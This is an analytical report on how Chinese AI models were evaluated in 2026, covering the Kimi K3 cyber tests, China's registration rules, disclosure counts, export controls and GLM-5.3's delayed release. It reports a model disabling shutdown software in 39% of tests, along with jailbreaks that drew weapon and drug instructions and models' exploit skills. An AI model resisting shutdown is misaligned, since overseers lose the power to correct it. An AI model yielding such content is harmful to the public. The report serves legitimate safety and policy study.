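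In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for something similar, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). He wanted an AI safety supervision platform that would track potential risks and lead to regular guidance on preventing them. The Hong Kong news service's report doesn't connect the platform with Concordia, and a ministry responsible for counter-intelligence may prefer to run its own. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was sharply lowering the cost of cyberattacks and endangering China's critical infrastructure. Concordia's monitoring relies on public APIs, so it can't test one of those two models, Mythos Preview.

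Businesses that buy AI models are a more natural audience. They can't inspect closed models, so comparing refusal rates or resistance to jailbreaks on one scale helps them choose between vendors. A developer that loses customers over a bad score has a reason to improve its next model, although there is no public example of the platform causing this.

The clearest sign of interest from a developer is that DeepSeek separately commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed beforehand on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. On paper, these terms give the evaluator more freedom than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but an evaluator that hopes for another commission still has a reason to be lenient.

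DeepSeek could at least act on this assessment, which isn't certain with Concordia's unsolicited scores, but the timing limits its usefulness for the model tested. If the number in the model's name stands for 13 August, Concordia AI published its findings 105 days after that version's date. Global Times was already describing version 4.1 as DeepSeek's latest that month.

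## Kimi K3: the US and UK institutes test without negotiated access

The American and British institutes have trouble getting access to Chinese models, much as Chinese evaluators do with closed American ones. CAISI and UK AISI have agreements with American developers but no known agreement with Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the two institutes had to test it largely as paying customers would.

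### Seven days from release to assessment

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026. Moonshot sold access to it immediately but promised the weights only by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so they could not have downloaded the model the way any outsider could after the release.

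The institutes didn't name the interface they used, but they wrote that the specifics of K3's "hosting setup" had led them to run only a selective set of cyber tests. They most likely queried a copy on servers that Moonshot or a hosting company controlled. Evaluators may not want to send private test material through such servers, and the service may also have been too slow for long tests. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi described access in that period as spotty.

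Seven days is still a very short publication lag, even compared with UK AISI's 25 days for GPT-6 Astra. The institutes already had their tests and the American scores to compare against, and no developer had to approve the text.

How soon results come out also depends on whether an institute's superiors want to publish them. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the American institute tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leadership couldn't decide what to do with them.

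### The two tests

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Its 41 vulnerabilities date from after 2023 and are in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must first reach the faulty code and reproduce the crash. It must then become able to read and write memory at will, and to control the order in which the program runs. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

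The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that UK AISI had used for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

| | ExploitBench score | Arbitrary code execution | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
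| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

Before Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model. The institutes did not name the American models. K3 never reached the last stage, so its 32.2% score is all partial credit for earlier stages.

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate p runs between the solutions of two equations:

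1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.25%

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 44.5%

K3's true success rate might therefore be anywhere from one in 400 attempts to almost one in two. The strongest American models finished the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If K3 were as reliable as the model with six successes, and the two models' seven combined successes fell at random among their twenty attempts, K3 would get one or none of them about 3% of the time. For the model with seven, the figure is 1%. The difference in reliability is probably real, although picking the best American models for the comparison slightly overstates their reliability.

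The ExploitBench result is firmer. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 9%, while the American models succeeded on almost half. The interval assumes the vulnerabilities are equally hard, which they aren't, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Even at a true success rate of 10%, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, much as UK AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview. They cautioned that the test network's builders had planted a route through it.

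### Safeguards off on one side

The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled. Only the developers can disable these, so the American results depend on the institutes' agreements with them. The institutes could only test K3 as Moonshot served it, so any refusals by K3 would have exaggerated the gap between it and the American models.

The exaggeration is probably small here because the institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. They published no refusal counts, and a few of the failures may have been low-effort attempts, but these could hardly explain the difference between 0 and 20.

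The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of what the models can do, but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get them to do. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, whereas K3 attempts them, so for a criminal with ordinary paid access the gap is narrower, and K3 may even be ahead. The institutes could have measured this by also running the American models with safeguards on, but they published no such scores.

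Other features of the test probably did hold K3 back. thezvi found that it was slow and used a lot of tokens, so it may have reached the 100-million-token cap sooner than its rivals. UK AISI also wrote that it hadn't tuned its set-up to the open-weight models it tested earlier and had probably underestimated them slightly. There was little time to tune the set-up to K3 in a week.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge. Removing refusals would add little to a model that rarely refuses, but extra training could teach it skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and held back the new model's weights for safety testing because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro, announced in October, as K3 with further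 training and reports that it excels at software-security work. Both companies had far more computing power and data than an evaluator or a criminal group would, so these gains show roughly what is possible with a developer's resources.

K3 in particular might have room to improve at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that it came close to the best American models on general benchmarks, scoring 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its exploit scores were less than half of theirs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain the uneven scores, because Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of Fable's answers. If so, someone with suitable training examples might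 be able to fill the gap. The explanation is untested, though, and thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

Irregular, a security company that has worked with UK AISI, later ran K3 on its own servers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to get a verified solve on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which GLM-5.2 had solved nothing. K3 had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, which asks for open-ended vulnerability research on real targets. Irregular judged K3 more reliable over long sessions than earlier open models but still clearly behind the best closed ones. It reached much the same conclusions as the July assessment, using different tests and a self-hosted copy.

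Even compressed to four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Loading them would take eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and running the model would take more memory. Fudan's main experiments used servers with eight GPUs. Anyone may inspect the published weights, but few academic groups can afford the hardware to run a model this size.

### How many months behind?

Days before the K3 assessment, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute measured it by finding the closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. It tested the models on its cyber ranges and on 70 short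 tasks, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

CAISI makes a similar estimate from a broader mix of abilities. By Just Security's count, it has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model of its time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

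| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all abilities combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
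| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |

The K3 row is an inference from average step counts. K3 averaged 17 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 in UK AISI's April results. The lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone ranges from five to eight months, so any single figure depends heavily on the test.

Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is also disputed. CAISI's DeepSeek report showed it widening, while UK AISI found it narrowing in cyber. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited independent measures on which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and raised the suspicion that CAISI had a political agenda. CAISI belongs to a department with an interest in American success, but the two institutes measured different abilities, so neither result refutes the other.

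A gap that shrinks in months can grow in ability if the frontier speeds up. Applying UK AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months to the old lag and its later one of 4.7 months to the new gives

old lag: 2^(6/8) to 2^(10/8) ≈ 1.7 to 2.4 times

new lag: 2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2.8 times

By this rough measure, the closed models' lead did not shrink. Defenders care about both numbers because the months are how long they have to prepare, and the ratio is how much stronger the models available to them are in the meantime.

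UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Closed models have since moved well past "The Last Ones". On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again with safeguards disabled, had taken over a hardened simulated network with no planted route in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's rollout began in September, so if the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

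### What Moonshot, Washington and American buyers did

Moonshot published the weights after the assessment, as planned, under a custom licence that, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, lets others run K3 on their own infrastructure. Moonshot isn't known to have responded to the finding about safeguards, and four days would have been very little time to fix the safeguards. In October it also promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

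In Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the result, posting that K3 remained behind America's leading models and crediting American innovators. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, published in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Shen (2026) wrote that the finding challenged American anxiety about Chinese open models. Neither interpretation addresses UK AISI's concern that open-weight releases are permanent.

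The anxiety didn't go away. Kratsios kept up the accusations against Moonshot, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). These accusations and threats concerned how Chinese companies build their models, so a test of K3's hacking skills could do little to support or weaken them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that evaluations have shown a Chinese lag all year without changing the American belief that China is catching up.

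By November a newer model had made the July finding out of date. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. Five months is within UK AISI's range, so the lag had hardly changed, but the level that open models had reached was alarming, as was the committee's estimate that a few thousand dollars of computing would remove the safeguards.

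The committees also described breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, which would mean that a model months behind the frontier can be capable enough for such attacks.

The K3 result seems to have been of little use to American buyers. The committees found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their cost, the freedom to customise them and their near-frontier performance. It matters little to a company choosing a coding assistant if the model is bad at attacking Chrome. Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, is a bigger risk. Earlier CAISI reports had found Chinese models especially vulnerable to this, but the K3 assessment didn't cover it.

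### Why the institutes had to test as outsiders

The institutes tested K3 after release because they had no agreement with Moonshot for earlier access, not because they are Western. UK AISI is foreign to both OpenAI and Moonshot, yet OpenAI gives it models before release and switches off the filters. An American university without an agreement gets the same filtered API for a closed American model as any other customer. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had given a Chinese state body a model without safeguards. In each case the depth of access depends on what the developer has agreed with that evaluator.

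Moonshot has little reason to sign an agreement with CAISI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which keeps the Entity List of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. Z.ai is already on that list. Moonshot would have been giving an early copy of K3 to a government whose officials accuse the company of theft and are considering restrictions on its products. UK AISI might look less threatening, but it shares results with CAISI.

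Without Moonshot's cooperation, the institutes had no earlier checkpoints or internal documents and could run only some of their tests. They still had their budgets, their simulated networks and scores that no Chinese academic group could produce, from American models tested with safeguards off. Once Moonshot published the weights, they could also fine-tune K3 and study its internal activations. UK AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models when the weights came out, but by late October it had listed no such evaluation on its blog.

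## What the Chinese state checks before a model is released

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has required a review before a company can open a chatbot to the Chinese public. Moonshot must go through this review, but dealing with CAISI or UK AISI is voluntary.

### Registration, step by step

The legal basis for these checks is the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which require providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). These phrases cover almost any chatbot that the public can use. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China,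 such as a laboratory that trains a model for research.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the detailed tests in a February 2024 technical document on the basic security requirements for these services. A national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025. A developer goes through roughly four steps, described here using the 2024 figures.

1. It checks its training data. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. The developer must also drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

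2. It tests the model's answers. It writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. It also tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

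3. It files the results with the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials read the file and question the model themselves.

4. The CAC's national office makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services that pass. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter provincial procedure.

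The developer therefore runs most of the tests itself, or hires a firm to run them, and the state checks the work.

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. Terrorism and violence appear in the first group, as content that a model must not produce. The 2024 document also told providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these.

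A pass on these tests shows little about dangerous capabilities. A model that can't write an exploit passes, and so does one that can write an exploit but refuses. The pass marks are also averages, which suit a regulator worried about what millions of users will see. For weapons, a single correct answer may be too many. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5% of the questions it should refuse, which is the most the standard allows, and someone rewords a question 20 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one answer would be

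1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but a determined user can choose wordings that are more likely to work.

### Weights published for download

Registration applies to services offered to the Chinese public. Uploading weights to Hugging Face isn't offering such a service, so on the face of the Measures the upload alone doesn't trigger a review. But under the 2024 document, a company that builds a public service on someone else's model has to choose one already on the register.

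Most Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China on the models they publish, which gives them a reason to train political limits into the weights. A user abroad who downloads one of these models gets the refusal training but not the keyword filters, which stay on the company's servers.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing could certainly stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He also points out that Mandarin generally uses the same word for "safety" and "security", which often causes confusion when Chinese officials describe what they have tested.

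### Two kinds of early testing

| | CAC registration | CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Compulsory for public services | Voluntary agreement with the developer |
| Main subject | Prohibited content and training data | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities |
| Who tests | The developer or a firm it hires, then officials | The institutes' own staff |
| What they test | The service, with its filters | Often a model with safeguards reduced or removed |
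| What the public sees | The names of approved services | Detailed scores for some models, little or nothing for others |

Carvao says both states want to examine powerful models before release in case enforcement afterwards comes too late, but that the Chinese system is deeply tied to information control. The CAC's review has the advantage of being mandatory. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that American companies would have to pass the same screening to offer a model to the public in China, and argues that Washington could therefore fairly require safety tests of Chinese models.

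Outside researchers can see that a service passed the Chinese checks, but not its scores, the test questions or what officials asked the developer to change. Much of CAISI's work is just as opaque.

### Could the gate cover dangerous capabilities?

The case for extending the review is that the hard institutional part already exists. China has a regulator that can stop a launch, a filing procedure that companies know, and a standard to which it could add tests. The headline of Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes the same point. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* similarly argues that the government already has the tools to make companies adopt frontier safety policies, which set out what a developer will test for and what it will do about the results, and that such policies would serve the Communist Party's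 stated goals.

China has also held back products before. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first of its kind in the world.

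ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* is a fictional account of how an extension might begin. Z.ai realises that its next model is dangerously capable and takes a plan for restricted release to the CAC, which announces the plan as its own initiative. This route is plausible because the company would know about the danger before the regulator did.

One reason for doubt is that the review covers services, while the models that most worry foreign governments spread as downloads. Adding a hacking test to chatbot registration wouldn't stop the same company from publishing the weights unless the rule also covered publication.

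The existing review has also handled dangerous requests poorly, although its rules prohibit much of the content. In December 2025, Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that researchers at the China Media Project had easily obtained instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, using a three-year-old jailbreak. They ran tests on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's extra risk controls were presumably on. The researchers chose their own prompts and reported no success rates, so the tests don't show how often the jailbreak works, but a filter that fails against an old, simple trick doesn't give much protection.

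Developers' attitudes may matter as much as the rules. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. A lab with that attitude would probably run whatever tests the standard named, with only as much effort as it needed to pass. This is a serious flaw in testing for dangerous capabilities, because weak elicitation, which can miss those capabilities, would suit the developer. The CAC would need its own staff or contractors who could elicit a model's capabilities as thoroughly as UK AISI does.

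*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 the industry ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build a new benchmark. It will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 document, so the ministry has probably adopted the CAC's list. Automated stress tests and human reviewers will look for invented facts, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The benchmark doesn't fill the gap, because none of its six dimensions covers what a model could do for an attacker.

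It remains unclear whether officials would be willing to restrict open releases. Webster expects them to do so only when risks that they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of openness. They may also count on American developers, whose models are some months ahead, to run into new dangers first. A serious incident could change this, though Webster thinks Beijing might still respond by requiring safeguards and leaving most open releases alone.

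### Who could ask for early access?

No Chinese university group is publicly known to have an agreement like CAISI's, under which developers hand over models before release for dangerous-capability tests. The obvious body to negotiate one would be the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, found that the association mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of taking on testing at home.

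The association's design explains much of this. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Singer and colleagues argue that this structure spares the government from choosing one of them over the others. It also lets China take part in international talks without imposing binding safety requirements on its own developers, at a time when its leaders' first priority is economic growth. Prominent members such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying have influence with the government, but the association's official status is ambiguous, and a developer would have no obligation to give it a model on request.

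Some of the members test models, and one, CAICT, is better placed to negotiate. It works with an industry alliance to bring companies into its tests, and Z.ai has reported giving it a model without safeguards. But ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) notes that CAICT doesn't publicly attribute scores to companies. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a desire for power and for hostility to humanity, but later updates were narrower. Companies may well take part because the results are anonymous, in which case giving researchers wider access would put their participation at risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills, but it also trains its own models, so other developers might see it as a competitor.

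Chinese researchers have also had less need to ask for non-public access, because developers publish so many models for download or sell access to them. Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public API in October 2026. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or non-public access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. State reviewers who concentrate on prohibited content have no reason to look for this behaviour.

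China relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

### What developers publish

If the state's results stay private, outsiders depend on what companies publish, and this is very little. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports the count:

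| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All models reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 presumably had some statement about safety that didn't meet SemiAnalysis's definition, which required a specific result for a named model on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety didn't count.

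The definition is good for showing what a reader can verify, but the resulting percentage makes disclosure look worse than it is for the major models. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, that counts as one release with results and seven without. The 857 releases also include 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

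The count can't show how much testing took place, because companies may have tested models privately, and those with registered services must have run at least the CAC's content tests. It also doesn't show that Chinese developers are worse than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but their share would probably fall too if every small model and variant were counted.

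SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This narrower finding is more informative because it doesn't depend on the size of the denominator. The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI came out too late to be counted.

Chinese law doesn't require such tests. The latest version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission. But according to SemiAnalysis, it creates no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, and the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that reviewers for the Future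 of Life Institute's index credited China's requirements on content labelling and incident reporting with giving its companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The same reviewers gave all the Chinese companies a D grade.

### The draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed the first formal control that would apply to model weights themselves. The draft adds 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, and 23 of them concern AI. Exports would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk (2026) examined in detail:

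- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, and the largest were at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations, on overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures.

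Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints, source code and training methods. The draft also bans exports of some AI systems that generate malicious code and requires a licence for some tools that find software vulnerabilities.

In its published answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry said that open-sourcing would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could in most cases export as soon as they reported. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the rules, as would selling access through an API or app. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but automatic licences would be available if the company used its own overseas cloud.

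The licensing rules aren't in force. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treated them as a proposal. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says companies must register when they license model weights for use abroad, and warns them not to assume the promised exemptions already apply. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of registration as unsettled.

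In the first cases, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered smoothly and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a 22 October report by a state-media account, relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Neither company had a model above 2 trillion parameters on ChinaTalk's list, so they presumably registered because of the top-ten condition or out of caution.

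If licences stay automatic, little will change for evaluators, though developers will have some extra paperwork. If officials begin to refuse or delay them, outsiders would have less access to downloadable weights, the deepest access they have now. Fudan's replication tests, Irregular's runs of K3 on its own servers and any fine-tuning by UK AISI all depend on those weights. Foreign evaluators would have only the public API for new models above the thresholds. Models already published would remain available but would quickly become outdated. Attackers would also lose access to the new weights, which is the best argument for such limits.

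Chinese groups would face the same loss if a company stopped publishing, although it could still give them the weights privately, since a transfer inside China isn't an export. A private arrangement would be harder for a foreign institute. Key checkpoints are on the list, so a Chinese developer would probably need a licence to send one to UK AISI before release, and safety testing isn't among the cases for which the ministry promised automatic approval. Giving the institute API access with the filters switched off would be simpler, because the ministry has said that API access isn't an export of the model.

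The draft might also affect evaluators. Placing in the top ten of a public ranking of model safety could make a model subject to the draft's controls, which gives developers a reason to stay out of rankings. The limits on tools for finding vulnerabilities could apply to the hacking agents that Chinese groups build for their tests and share with colleagues abroad. ChinaTalk also points out that companies have an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rules become final, which would leave even less time to test them before release.

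## GLM-5.3: a Chinese developer delays its weights for safety testing

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, although China's published rules appear to have allowed it to upload them as soon as it finished training the model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls.

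### From announcement to download

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. On the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's cyber skills "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Both can be true if the training worked better than planned, but a company that trains a model in cyber skills can schedule the safety tests in advance.

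Z.ai described a staged release. Selected launch partners would use the model first, in controlled environments, and more would join later. The most sensitive cyber functions would be open only to verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, however, could use GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced, SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported. The Interconnects newsletter's *GLM-5.3* said API access would come soon, while other outlets listed the API among the first ways to use the model. Compared with paying subscribers, the partners therefore probably got a less restricted version but not much of a head start.

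Tse and colleagues later described a tidier sequence, in which partners evaluated the model, Z.ai then broadened access and released the API, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Their only source is Z.ai's post of 14 August. The company was still planning evaluations at that point, so the post can't show that it finished them. Three of the framework's eight contributors also work for Z.ai.

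Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August. The Italian technology company noze dates them to 25 August in *GLM-5.3*, so Z.ai may have uploaded the files before it announced them. The delay was therefore 11 to 14 days.

### The scores behind the delay

Z.ai justified the delay with its own test results:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American score Z.ai listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
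| CyberGym | Finding vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attacks completed, of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, according to figures from its developer that nobody outside the company had verified when it published them.

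Part of the doubling on ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark that UK AISI and CAISI had used on Kimi K3, could come from a difference in test set-up. Z.ai describes its test settings only for GLM-5.3. Its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 24.4% and 32.2%, are exactly those that the two institutes published in July, so the company probably copied them. If so, the old and new models ran in different set-ups.

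The score also isn't a success rate. Z.ai, following the benchmark's official rules, went through the tasks in three "revisions" and credited the model with every capability it reached in any of them. If every capability were equally hard and the three rounds were independent, the chance q of reaching one in a single round would follow from

1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.544, which gives q ≈ 23%

Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model tends to succeed on the same ones each time, so the figure for a single round is between 23% and 54%.

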